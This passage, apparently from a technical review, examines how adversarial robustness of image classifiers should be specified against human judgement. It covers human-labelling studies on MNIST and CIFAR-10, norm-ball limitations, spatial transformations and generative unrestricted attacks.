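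The new risk removes the penalty for following a real change of class, but it adds no penalty for missing one. A classifier that answers A throughout the square of radius 0.5 has no adversarial risk at $(0, 0)$, even though the judge's label changes at $(0, 0.4)$, because the definition skips points where that label changes. The full property counts this error. The older definition is still in use. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) defines the risk with a penalty of 1 for any point that a permitted change can move into the opposite class, whatever a person would call the changed point.

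### A limit that applies to every classifier

Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, prove a limit that doesn't depend on how a classifier works. They consider all possible images with $n$ by $n$ pixels and $h$ colour values per pixel, each value between 0 and 1. They call a class "interesting" if it contains at least one image and at most half of all possible images. Since two classes can't both contain more than half, at most one non-empty class escapes this description. For any classifier, any interesting class and any $c > 0$, the share of images in the class whose label survives every change of up to

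$$2 + c\sqrt{h}\,n$$

colour values is less than $2e^{-2c^2}$.

With $c = 1.5$ that share is 2.2%. For a CIFAR-10 image, with $n = 32$ and $h = 3$, the number of changes is 85 out of 3,072 values. In every interesting class, an attacker who may alter 85 values by any amount can therefore move nearly 98% of the images out of the class. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, he needs to alter 583 of 150,528 values, or about 0.4%. The share of values he needs to alter shrinks as images grow, because the number of values grows with $n^2$ and the number of changes only with $n$.

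A simple classifier shows where the $n$ comes from. It labels a 32-by-32 black-and-white image "dark" if fewer than half of its 1,024 pixels are white, and "light" otherwise. About 95% of these images have between 480 and 544 white pixels, so flipping 33 pixels or fewer is enough to change their label. The typical number of flips needed is proportional to the square root of the number of pixels, which is $n$ for an $n$-by-$n$ image. Dai and Gifford use a classifier of this kind to prove that no universal bound can be better than theirs by more than a constant factor. To prove their bound, they treat each image as a point connected to all images that differ from it in one value. In this network, nearly all the points in any set containing at most half of the network's points are close to the set's edge.

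The theorem doesn't make certification hopeless, because it limits only fairly large changes. For 8-bit CIFAR-10 images, another of their theorems gives an L2 size of about 3.4 for the same 98%, while the certificates of Hu and colleagues on that dataset have radii of 0.14 and 0.42. For L-infinity the limit is 1, which is the full range of a colour value and so has no effect.

The percentages also give every possible image equal weight, and nearly all possible images look like static. Under this weighting, most "dog" images would probably be noisy pictures in which a dog is only just visible, so small changes can easily hide it. The theorem does not show that ordinary photographs of dogs lie near the edge of the class.

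Dai and Gifford also apply the theorem to people. They imagine a room with a monitor and a person who gives each image one label from a list, or none. A computer stores each answer and returns it if the same image comes up again, so the room is a classifier and the theorem covers it. If people leave at least half of all images unlabelled, which seems safe given how many are static, then the labelled images form an interesting class. A small change can therefore turn most labelled images into unlabelled ones. Dai and Gifford connect this with line drawings, where a few strokes across a photograph, or even static, are enough to add a parachute. They conclude that a vision system that sees as people do "ought not be robust to small perturbations".

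The small changes behind this conclusion, however, are often plain to see, like the parachute, so people's sensitivity to them doesn't excuse a network that fails on changes nobody can see. The theorem also shows only that a small change can move an image out of its class, possibly to "no label", where the full property doesn't restrict the classifier. It therefore gives no upper limit on $\varepsilon^*(x)$, the distance to a different label. It does rule out requiring a constant label in balls of this size around every labelled image, because the human judge would fail the same test.

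### What an attacker may submit

The full property covers every legal input, but a real attacker may have less freedom than that, or more. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, sort attackers by what they can submit:

| Category | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | a given input with changes that no person can detect | none found |
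| Content-preserving perturbation | a given input with any changes that keep its content | a pirated boxing match, cropped to evade a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | anything that a person would take for a real input | a disguise that gets a banned person past a camera and the guards |
| Content-constrained input | anything that carries a certain content | spam, malware |
| Unconstrained input | anything | a fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

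"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" (2018) reports no compelling example of a real product or service whose attackers would have to keep their changes undetectable. Attackers may prefer subtle changes, but if those fail they can usually make obvious ones. People who watch a pirated boxing match, for example, don't mind a cropped picture. Yet well over fifty papers on defences gave the attacker a random image and allowed only changes within a small norm ball, a setting closest to the one where changes must be undetectable.

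Small norm bounds don't describe even that category well, because they exclude slight shifts of the picture. Gilmer and colleagues note that a larger epsilon doesn't help, because at any given distance some images look plainly different from the original while others take a long time to tell apart from it.

Norm balls also need a starting image, and in the last three categories there isn't one. A spammer, for example, can draw an image from scratch. The human judge's task also differs in each case. A guard at a gate judges whether a face looks real, while the test for malware is whether the program still works. The oracle $\mathcal{O}$ identifies only what an input shows, so for some systems a specification would need another function.

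Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, offer a scheme general enough to hold most of these variants. Given an input $x$, the attacker looks for an $x^*$ that meets three constraints:

- admissibility: $x^*$ belongs to a set $\tilde{X}$ of permitted inputs;
- distance: a measure $\mu(x, x^*)$ stays within a limit $\alpha$;
- target behaviour: the model's behaviour changes in a stated way, by at least $\beta$.

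Verification means proving that no such $x^*$ exists. The paper fits 19 attacks and verification methods into the scheme. For local robustness, $\mu$ is a norm and the behaviour is a change of label. For semantic changes, the user can restrict $\tilde{X}$ to, for example, brighter and darker versions of $x$. The user can also describe a scene by the positions of its objects, measure distance between descriptions, and use a graphics program to produce the images.

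The scheme doesn't include a human judge, but it can. If we let $\tilde{X}$ be the set of legal inputs, drop the distance limit and choose $f(x^*) \neq \mathcal{O}(x^*)$ as the behaviour, we recover the full property. The scheme shows clearly which choices a specification depends on, but someone still has to supply $\mathcal{O}$.

### Judges who disagree or are wrong

So far $\mathcal{O}$ has been a function, so each image has exactly one answer. But people disagree with one another, and the same person may answer differently on another day. Dai and Gifford store the first answer, which makes the answers consistent but not necessarily correct. Tramèr and colleagues asked a panel and accepted a label only if at least 70% agreed on it.

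We can turn their rule into a definition. For a threshold $t$ above one half, let $\mathcal{O}_t(x)$ be the label that at least a share $t$ of the panel chooses, or $\bot$ if there is no such label. If seven of ten people read an image as a 3 and three read it as a 5, the image is a legal 3 at $t = 0.7$ and has no label at $t = 0.8$. Raising the threshold can remove images from the legal set but never changes the labels of those that remain, so a classifier with the full property at one threshold has it at every higher one. However, the property covers fewer images at a high threshold, and at $t = 1$ a single careless judge can remove any image.

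Leaving out disputed images helps verification because the classifier's boundary can be slightly off without violating the full property. If people disagree about images with $v$ between 0.25 and 0.35, the classifier may switch from A to B anywhere in that range. If people all switched at exactly $v = 0.3$, the classifier would have to switch there too.

People's judgements also depend on how they are asked. Gilmer and colleagues observe that people's ability to notice a change depends on how long they look and whether they have a reason to search for it, and they cite evidence that adversarial changes can fool people who have little time. Someone who glances at an image can judge it differently from someone who studies it beside the original, so a specification based on human judgement should state the viewing time, the instructions and the size of the panel, just as it states epsilon.

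People sometimes agree on the wrong label. A good disguise can fool every guard, but a face recognition system should still identify the person wearing it. In Suggala and colleagues' framework, robustness and accuracy conflict again when the judge is not Bayes-optimal. Minimising the ordinary risk favours the true label, minimising the adversarial risk favours the judge's label, and the weight between them determines the balance. This hardly matters for labels like "cat" or "handwritten 3", since an image is a 3 largely because people read it as one. But when a label depends on facts people can't see in the image, a proof that the classifier agrees with the judge would also certify the judge's mistakes.

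### Classifiers that may decline to answer

The full property places no requirement on inputs without a label. That is acceptable for a digit classifier shown a photograph of a dog, but not for the stolen phone. A pattern that nobody would call a face has no label, so the property permits any response to it, including unlocking the phone. Voice assistants have the same weakness. Gilmer and colleagues describe earlier attacks in which devices acted on sounds that people could not understand as speech. For such systems, the classifier must be able to answer "no label", and the specification must require that answer wherever $\mathcal{O}(x) = \bot$.

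Allowing a classifier to abstain on legal inputs as well makes it easier to avoid errors. We could then require only that

$$\text{for every } x \text{ with } \mathcal{O}(x) \neq \bot: \quad f(x) \in \{\mathcal{O}(x), \bot\}$$

In the two-number example, a classifier meets this requirement if it answers A when $v$ is at most 0.2, answers B when $v$ is at least 0.4, and gives no answer in between, even though its designer knows only roughly where the human label changes. A classifier that never answers also meets it, so the specification must also set a minimum share of legal inputs that get an answer. A verifier can't establish that share by examining the network alone, because it depends on which inputs occur in use and which of them people would label.

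## Experiments in which people relabel images inside the norm ball

Estimating $\varepsilon^*(x)$, the smallest change that gives an image a different human label, requires altering images and asking people to label them. Two groups have done this inside norm balls that researchers use as benchmarks, one with handwritten digits and the other with CIFAR-10.

### Turning one digit into another

Tramèr and colleagues used MNIST, a dataset of 28 by 28 pixel greyscale images of digits, because in 2020 it was the only dataset on which networks were robust to large changes. They did not tailor the altered digits to any network, so that they could test every model on a single labelled set, since human labels are expensive.

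For L0 distance, the attack starts from a test digit, say an 8. A program takes the training images of all other classes and tries rotating them by up to 20 degrees, shifting them by up to 6 pixels, shearing by up to 20% and resizing by up to 50%. These changes should not affect how a person labels the images. The program keeps the version that differs from the 8 in the fewest pixels, for example a 3 that lies almost on top of it.

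Copying the whole 3 over the 8 would change more pixels than necessary. The program therefore marks the pixels where the two images differ by more than half the brightness range and sorts them into clusters. One cluster may be the strokes that close the loops of the 8, while the others only reflect how somebody wrote that 3. The program tries every combination of clusters (three clusters give eight candidates) and uses a generator trained on digits to score how plausibly each candidate belongs to its intended class. This step halves the number of changed pixels on average. The successful images differ from the originals in about 26 of 784 pixels.

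For L-infinity, the program doesn't have to choose which pixels to change, because each can change by up to epsilon independently. It picks a target class that suits the digit (a 1 becomes a 7 or a 4), aligns an example of that class with the digit, and changes each pixel towards the example as far as epsilon allows. One of the researchers also altered 50 test digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the limit.

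The two radii tested, 0.3 and 0.4, are very large because nearly every MNIST pixel is close to 0 (black) or 1 (white). At 0.4, the background can rise to 0.4 and the strokes can fall to 0.6. At 0.5, both could reach the same grey, so the ball around practically every digit would contain the same blank image.

### How often people changed the label

Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. They were unanimous on 98 of the 100 unaltered images, and more than 90% agreed on the other two, so disagreement about the altered digits is unlikely to come from carelessness. An alteration was supposed to count as successful if at least 70% of the judges agreed on a label other than the original. The last three columns give the share of successfully altered images on which a network agreed with the new human label:

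| Altered images | Human label changed | Undefended network | Network trained against attacks at 0.3 | Binary-ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, automated | 55% | 80% | 56% | 47% |
| L-infinity 0.3, automated | 21% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| L-infinity 0.3, by hand | 26% | – | – | – |
| L-infinity 0.4, automated | 37% | 51% | 16% | 8% |
| L-infinity 0.4, by hand | 88% | – | – | – |

Some of these percentages appear to use a looser standard than the 70% rule. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the study, gives a finer count. At 0.3, the judges agreed on a new label for only 14 of the 100 automated images, agreed on the old label for 74 and reached no consensus on 12. The 21% is presumably the share of images for which a new label got the most votes. The L0 figure has the same problem. The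 later paper reports 55 images with a new label, 34 with the old one and 18 without consensus, which adds up to 107. The earlier paper has 48 instead of 55, which brings the total to 100.

No such breakdown exists for the 37%, so it may be too high as well. The 88% is more reliable, because Tramèr and colleagues state that at least 70% of the judges agreed on each of those new labels.

The hand-made images give a rough idea of $\varepsilon^*$. A person with an image editor could change the label of about a quarter of the digits at 0.3 and nearly nine in ten at 0.4. For most MNIST digits, the smallest label-changing perturbation is therefore below 0.4. It could be well below that, since a more skilful person might succeed with a smaller perturbation. The automated attack changed less than half as many labels at 0.4, so its failures are poor evidence that a ball contains no label-changing images.

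Jacobsen and colleagues add that some pairs of digits are easier to turn into each other than others. So even on MNIST, a single radius will be too large for some images and too small for others.

### A certificate that proves errors

Zhang and colleagues had trained a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at L-infinity 0.4. It gave 96% of the 100 automated images at that radius their original test label, about as expected from the proof. It agreed with the human judges on only 63% of them, or 60% according to the paper's introduction. On the hand-made images it agreed with the judges 12% of the time, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits.

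These scores follow almost entirely from the human labels. A network that always keeps the original label agrees with people on 63% of the images if people change their labels on 37%, and on 12% if they change them on 88%. Even a network with a certified accuracy of 100% would have scored no higher.

Tramèr and colleagues stress that the proof is mathematically correct. But the researcher with the image editor found a differently labelled image in the balls around 44 of 50 test digits. Given the small sample, the true share is probably between 76% and 94%. A certificate that the network gives the same label throughout one of these balls also proves that it mislabels at least one image there. If we count a digit as robust only when the network agrees with people throughout the ball, this network's robust accuracy at 0.4 is probably no more than about 12%, not 87%.

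### Whether robust training makes this worse

In the table, both defended networks agree with people less often than the undefended one does, but the samples are small. At 0.3 there were only 21 successfully altered images, so the undefended network's 33% is seven images. The result also depends on which undefended network is used. The one in the 2019 version agreed with people on none of the L-infinity images, and on the L0 images it did slightly worse than one of the attack-trained networks.

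A second experiment is more convincing because it varies only the strength of the defence. Tramèr and colleagues trained the same type of network against PGD attacks at radii from 0 to 0.4. Networks trained at larger radii agreed with people less often on the altered images. A network trained at 0.2 agreed with people less often than an undefended one on images altered by 0.3 or more. Protection against attack, by contrast, doesn't extend to larger radii. A network trained at 0.3 gets 92% of images right under attack at 0.3, but only 7% at 0.4.

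Jacobsen and colleagues describe a simple classifier that shows how a defence can have this effect. It rounds every pixel to black or white before classifying the image. Since MNIST pixels are already nearly black or white, the rounding removes most changes of less than about 0.5, which makes the classifier very robust. But if someone adds the missing strokes of a 4 to a 1 in a grey just under 0.5, a person sees a 4. The rounding deletes the new strokes, so the classifier receives the same 1 as before. Binary-ABS, the weakest network in the table, also begins by rounding.

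One possible remedy is to rotate and shift the training digits before attacking them, so that the network can't rely on how the digits happen to be positioned. The labels from networks trained this way matched people's labels more often, although at large radii they still matched less often than an undefended network's. The networks' accuracy under attack also dropped as epsilon grew. This drop is desirable at large radii, because a network could be highly accurate there only by giving some digits labels that people reject.

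For photographs, Tramèr and colleagues could cite only scattered evidence. A designed pattern of size 16/255 can make a cat look like a print on a shower curtain, and ImageNet has classes for both cats and shower curtains. Changes of 25/255 can reliably fool people who label CIFAR-10 images. Some defences nevertheless aimed to resist changes of 32/255. The usual CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255 seemed small compared with these sizes.

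### CIFAR-10 at 8/255

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked why CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was still unsolved after years of work. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still labels correctly after an attack. The researchers used 233 combinations of network and training set to derive formulas that predict how robust accuracy grows with more data and computing power. The formulas level off near 90%, so either the formulas were wrong or some of the attacked images were impossible to label correctly.

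Their best network had a robust accuracy of 73.71% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, so it failed on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team labelled the attacked and clean versions of each of these images, choosing among the ten classes and marking their confidence as low or high. They worked in batches of 100, at home or in the office, over several days. GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model that accepts images, also labelled the attacked versions and got 44% right.

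The researchers counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four raters chose the correct class, or if one rater chose it with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727, or 7.27% of the whole test set, were invalid. They called 39% of the invalid images, about 280, "deceptive", meaning that the network and most of the raters chose the same wrong class. In one of these, a horse had come to look like a dog. The other invalid images were ambiguous and showed no clear object.

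The network arguably made no mistake on a deceptive image, because it changed its label where people changed theirs. The image is therefore neither a sensitivity nor an invariance adversarial example. The benchmark counts an error because it still uses the old label.

### Where the 90% comes from

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate average human accuracy on the attacked test set at 90.46%. People labelled only the 2,629 difficult images, and on average got about 1,675 of them right, or 63.7%. The estimate assumes that they would also have got the other 7,371 right:

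$$\frac{7{,}371 + 1{,}675}{10{,}000} \approx 90.46\%$$

If we remove the 727 invalid images from the benchmark, 9,273 remain. The network is right on the same 7,371 as before, so its score rises:

$$\frac{7{,}371}{10{,}000} = 73.71\% \quad\longrightarrow\quad \frac{7{,}371}{9{,}273} = 79.49\%$$

The correction also raises the estimate for people, to 96.46%. The gap between people and the network is 16.8 percentage points before the correction and 17.0 after it. Invalid images make a perfect score unattainable, but they don't explain why the network does worse than people.

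Some of the human errors aren't due to the attack. Raters' accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the clean versions. If that means percentage points, they got about 89% of the clean versions right, and about a third of the shortfall from 100% to 90.46% isn't due to the attack. This is plausible because the network's accuracy on unaltered images is 93.68%, so about 630 of the 2,629 were images it got wrong even without the attack, and some of these may be hard for people too. The count of 727 doesn't separate images that the attack spoiled from images that were unclear to begin with.

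Bartoldson and colleagues point out that 90.46% is close to the limit their formulas predict. The match is weak evidence, because the predicted limit is an extrapolation far beyond any network yet trained, and the 90.46% figure assumes perfect human performance on three quarters of the images.

Because of that assumption, the study also misses the error that matters most for verification. The raters saw only images on which the network failed. If an attack turned a cat into something people would call a dog and the network still labeled it "cat", the benchmark counted the label as correct and no rater saw the image. The study therefore doesn't show how many of the other 7,371 images are invariance adversarial examples. The images were also designed to fool a network, and the researchers note that their figures don't show how well people would do on images designed to fool people.

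For certificates at 8/255, the study is still fairly reassuring. If all 280 or so deceptive images were clear before the attack, about 3% of the balls contain an image of another class, and a classifier that always agreed with people could reach a certified accuracy of at most about 97%. The true limit may be lower, because a search for images that change people's labels would probably find more. But the strongest network in the 2026 competition reaches only about 35% at this radius, so invalid images do not yet limit certified accuracy. On MNIST at 0.4, by contrast, the limit is around 12%, and the certified network had already far exceeded it.

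Robust accuracy has hardly moved since. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists 98 networks for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from RobustBench, the field's public leaderboard. The best has a robust accuracy of 75.28%, though the newest entries date from 2024. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 74.97% for a vision transformer. Both figures measure accuracy against known attacks, not certified accuracy.

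There seems to be no larger replication of the human study, although Bartoldson and colleagues put some of their images into an online quiz so that others could add to the estimate. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) raises the same concern about CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, arguing that some "successful" attacks at 8/255 alter the features people use to recognise the object.

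### When people are fooled too

Psychologists and machine learning researchers have also asked whether adversarial examples can fool people. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) adapted networks to imitate the first stages of human vision, then made images that fooled many different networks at once. These images influenced the answers of people who had only limited time to look.

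According to Bartoldson and colleagues, images made with ordinary networks fool people only under time limits. If so, people with enough time would still give these images their original labels. A network that changes its answer on one of them is then making an error, even if a hurried person would make the same one.

Gaziv and colleagues (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, studied larger changes and reached a stronger result. They found that changes with an L2 length of at most 30 can strongly disrupt people's answers or steer them to a chosen category. People's answers are stable under random noise up to about that length, which had suggested that people are insensitive to any change of this size. (On an image of the size VGG16 accepts, that much noise moves each colour value by about 20 steps out of 255.) But networks trained to resist attacks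 still change their answers completely under small, precisely chosen perturbations. Gaziv and colleagues reasoned that if these networks had become about as sensitive as people, then people should have the same weakness, so they used the networks to design the changes they tested on people.

Adding random noise of size epsilon and seeing that the picture looks the same does not show that the ball is safe, though this is a common way to justify a radius. Random noise almost never hits the few directions in which a small change creates a different object, and a verifier has to cover those directions too.

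It also means that the problem grows as networks become more robust. Changes that fool an ordinary network usually look like faint noise. A robust network ignores such noise, so an attacker has to change more substantial features, such as edges and textures, which people may notice too. Bartoldson and colleagues cite the finding that images made to attack robust networks mislead people more easily, and a 2023 study by Veerabadran and colleagues as further evidence that adversarial changes can fool people. But being fooled by the same images doesn't show that robust networks categorize images as people do, and the most recent work on the question is titled *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026).

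### Viewing time, forced choice and the number of raters

Hurried answers are weak evidence that the ball contains an image of another class, because people might correct themselves after a second look. Bartoldson and colleagues let their raters work at their own pace, so errors in their study are better evidence that the perturbation changed the image's class.

Their raters also had some advantages over ordinary viewers. They knew the dataset, and the web page told them the images were perturbed and kept a running score. But they also belonged to the team testing whether the images were invalid. It is unclear which way these influences would push the result, and using outside raters would settle the question.

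Forced choice creates another difficulty, because a rater who sees no object still has to choose one of ten classes and will be right about one time in ten. The published averages work out to about 14% correct answers on the invalid images, only slightly better than chance. The answer "dog" may therefore mean that the rater saw a dog or saw nothing, and the full property constrains the classifier only in the first case. The confidence ratings help to tell the two cases apart, but a "none of these" button would have measured the difference directly.

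The rule for combining answers also matters. Bartoldson and colleagues count an image as valid if two of four answers are correct, even if the other two raters see something else. Under the 70% rule of Tramèr and colleagues, all three people would have to agree, and many of the 1,902 valid images might lose their label.

More raters make each individual label more reliable. Tramèr and colleagues had 40 raters, but each saw only 50 altered digits, so a typical altered digit had about six to ten raters. Suppose 60% of all people would read an altered digit as a 3, which is below the 70% threshold. A group of ten raters would still reach the threshold 38% of the time, and a group of 40 only 13% of the time. These errors can go in both directions, so they affect the verdict on a single image more than the overall rate.

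Three people judged 2,629 images, and each person's accuracy fell by at least 21% under attack. With so many images, the results are reliable for those three people, but three are too few to show how much the public varies.

The number of images also limits what a study can show, especially when it finds that labels did not change. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), six people with unlimited time labelled photographs covered with geometric patterns, a change too large for any small norm ball. They chose among ten classes and got more than 93% right at every level of difficulty. The researchers concluded that the altered images were still valid. But each level had only 25 images, and even if people had labelled all 25 correctly, the pattern could still change the label of up to about one photograph in nine.

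## Attacks outside the norm ball, and a contest judged by people

A norm ball can contain images that people would classify differently from the original image. It also leaves out many images that people would label the same as the original, and an attacker can use any of these.

### Moving an edge by one pixel

A CIFAR-10-sized picture might show the side of a white lorry against a black background, with a vertical edge between them. If the camera moves slightly and the edge shifts by one pixel, a column of pixels turns from black to white. Every colour value in that column changes by 255/255, about 32 times the usual limit of 8/255, but people would still label the picture a lorry.

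A larger epsilon doesn't help, because an L-infinity ball of radius 255/255 contains every possible image. The column has 32 pixels with three values each, so the change has an L2 length of $\sqrt{96}$, or about 9.8, which is 23 times the largest radius at which Hu and colleagues certify CIFAR-10 images. The L0 norm works better in this example because only 96 of 3,072 values change, but shifting a typical photograph changes nearly every pixel.

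### Rotations and translations

Networks do fail on such changes. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (*Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, 2017) rotated test images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about 10% of their width and height, which is 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10. They combined 31 angles with five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, making 775 versions of each image, and counted the network as correct on an image only if it labelled every version correctly.

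| Network | Unaltered images | One random change | Worst of 775 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 99.3% | 94.2% | 26.0% |
| MNIST, trained against L-infinity attacks | 98.7% | 88.0% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L-infinity attacks | 80.2% | 58.3% | 6.0% |
| ImageNet, ordinary training | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |

Training against L-infinity attacks gave almost no protection against rotations and shifts on CIFAR-10, and it made the MNIST network much less accurate under them. The loss on MNIST came from shifts. With shifts alone, the defended network kept 34.1% accuracy and the ordinary network kept 89.8%. With rotations alone, they scored about the same (72.0% and 71.0%).

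Rotating or shifting a picture can push part of an object out of the frame, which might explain some of the errors. Engstrom and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a black border wide enough to keep the whole picture in view. Accuracy still fell from 91.8% to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.6% to 15.4% on ImageNet. They chose the ranges of rotation and shift to keep the pictures visually similar, but they didn't ask people to label the transformed pictures. It seems safe to assume that a horse tilted by 30 degrees is still a horse, though some handwritten digits may be less clear.

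PGD, the standard attack inside norm balls, is poor at finding these errors. With 200 steps it reduced the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy only to 62.7%, while trying ten random changes reduced it to 20.1%. The network's error rises and falls many times as the angle changes, so an attack that always moves toward higher error gets stuck. For the same reason, a proof has to cover the whole range of angles. Testing even 775 versions proves nothing about the angles in between, which lie up to a degree from the nearest one tested.

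Training on the worst of ten random changes, then taking a majority vote over several altered copies of each input, raised accuracy under the full search to 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet. This partly fixes the weakness, but only for changes the defender has identified in advance.

### Whether distance tracks human similarity

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, split the assumption behind norm balls into two claims. One is that similar-looking images are always close in the norm. They reject it using two of Engstrom and colleagues' rotated and shifted CIFAR-10 images. Both look much like their originals, but each is at an L2 distance of at least 15.8 from its original and differs from it in at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values.

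The other claim is that images close in the norm always look similar. To test it, the researchers recruited 399 people online and asked each to label 25 images using ten possible labels. One group saw unaltered images, another saw images altered to fool a network, and a third saw images altered by a similar amount but designed to mislead people too. For the digits, a member of the team made the third group's images by hand. For CIFAR-10, a program made both altered sets. It kept one set high and the other low on SSIM, a standard score of structural similarity between images.

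| Norm and images | Size of change | Unaltered | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, MNIST | 4% to 5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity, CIFAR-10 | 0.1, or about 25/255 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The percentages are people's average accuracy, measured against the original labels. In the L2 study, both sets of altered images are at an L2 distance of exactly 6 from the originals, yet people got 89% of one set right and 57% of the other. L2 distance alone therefore doesn't determine whether people can still recognise an image.

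People's average confidence on the altered digits was 4.2 out of 5, so they probably saw a different digit clearly. Average confidence was only about 3 on the two misleading CIFAR-10 sets, and many people may have been guessing. The distances are also large. A distance of 6 is about 14 times the largest CIFAR-10 radius that Hu and colleagues certify, and 0.1 is three times the usual 8/255.

Even so, the L2 result shows that enlarging the L2 ball isn't an easy fix. The harmless edge shift has a length of 9.8, but a change of length 6 can already make a picture hard to recognise. Any L2 ball large enough to include the shift will therefore often include images that people can't label reliably.

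Engstrom and colleagues suggest combining pixel distances with rotations and translations. Sharif and colleagues warn that combining measures doesn't necessarily fix their flaws. If an image counts as similar when it passes either of two tests, the combined set includes every misleading image that either test admits. If it must pass both, the set excludes every harmless image that either test rejects. This is a problem only when one of the tests is badly set. A ball small enough to be safe, joined with a modest range of rotations, is a correct specification and covers more than the ball alone.

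They also considered replacing the norm with SSIM, a similarity measure that gives identical images a score of 1. An image of a horse scored 0.36 against a slightly rotated and shifted copy of itself, while images of two different animals scored 0.89 against each other. They recommend that researchers assess similarity with human judgments as well as a formula.

### Images made from scratch

Some changes are hard to express as a formula at all. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) gives the examples of fake eyeglasses, stickers and 3D-printed objects. An attacker can also do without an original image. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, define an unrestricted adversarial example as any member of the set

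$$\{x : \mathcal{O}(x) \neq \bot \ \text{ and } \ f(x) \neq \mathcal{O}(x)\}$$

(in the notation used earlier for the labelling oracle). A classifier has the full property exactly when this set is empty.

To find members of the set, they trained a generator $g(z, y)$, which turns a latent code $z$ and a label $y$ into an image that should show $y$. They then searched for a code whose image fools the network under attack. To get an image of a 3 that the network reads as an 8, the search sets $y = 3$ and $t = 8$ and minimises

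$$-\log p_f(t \mid g(z,y)) \;+\; \lambda_1\, d(z, z^0) \;-\; \lambda_2 \log p_c(y \mid g(z,y))$$

Here $p_f$ is the confidence of the network under attack, and the first term pushes that network towards the wrong label. The second term penalizes $z$ if it is too far from a random starting code $z^0$, which keeps the results varied. In the third term, $p_c$ is the confidence of another classifier, trained alongside the generator, that the image still shows a 3. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ balance the three terms.

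This other classifier stands in for a person during the search, and it can be wrong. Song and colleagues therefore had five online workers label each finished image, with an "N/A" button for images that showed nothing recognisable, and took the majority vote. The majority vote matched the known label for 99.6% of ordinary MNIST digits.

| Network attacked | Success of attacks inside the ball | Generated images that people gave the intended label |
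|---|---|---|
| MNIST, certified by Raghunathan and colleagues | at most 35.0% | 86.6% |
| MNIST, certified by Kolter and Wong | at most 5.8% | 88.8% |
| MNIST, trained against attacks | 10.4% | 85.2% |
| House numbers, trained against attacks | 59.9% | 84.2% |
| Faces labelled male or female, trained against attacks | 20.5% | 91.1% |

For the two certified networks, the ball has radius 0.1 and the middle column is a proven limit. The attack selects images that the network misclassifies, so all 10,000 images generated against each network fooled it, and the last column is the share that were also valid. Song and colleagues say the certificates remain correct because they cover only small changes to existing digits. Because the images were selected this way, 88.8% is not the error rate to expect on ordinary handwriting.

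The generator did much worse on some digits than on others. People accepted only 48.3% and 57.3% of the images meant as a 1. Many of the accepted images also looked artificial. Shown a generated image beside a real one, workers picked out the generated one 77% to 78% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. An artificial-looking 3 still counts as a 3, but its appearance would matter to an attacker who has to avoid suspicion, one of the cases Gilmer and colleagues distinguish.

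Most of the errors were specific to the network under attack. Other MNIST networks labelled 77% to 95% of the valid images correctly when the attacker added no extra noise.

### Diffusion models and what raters are asked

Recent attacks use diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image by removing the noise in many small steps. *ScoreAdv* (2025) changes the image slightly at each step to make the target network more likely to give a chosen wrong label, which requires access to the network's internals. An attacker without that access usually builds the image against a substitute network and hopes that it also fools the target network.

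*Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) instead queries the network under attack during denoising and uses its scores to choose which class to steer the diffusion model towards. Earlier methods steered towards the original class or none, to keep the picture faithful. Steering towards another class could also change what people see, so such attacks particularly need human labels.

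Those labels are often missing. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, reviewed work on unrestricted attacks and found that many papers don't evaluate image quality. Others, including three papers on diffusion attacks from 2023 and 2025, use only automated scores, which predict human perception poorly. Several studies did ask people, but Fazlija and colleagues judge that none adequately measured whether the changes were noticeable.

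They ran a larger study with 346 participants and six attacks, three based on colour changes and three on diffusion models. Their definition of an unrestricted adversarial example is narrower than Song and colleagues'. The network must label the original image correctly and the altered version wrongly, while the most common human label stays the same. People's average rating of how modified the altered image looks must also be within a set tolerance of the rating for real images. All six attacks failed this last condition.

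*Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) searches the latent space of a generative model. Against defended networks, its success rate was on average 20 to 34 percentage points higher than those of rival attacks. Eight people were then asked a similar question, whether single images were original or modified. They called 91.5% of the clean images original, but 19.0% of the attacked ones.

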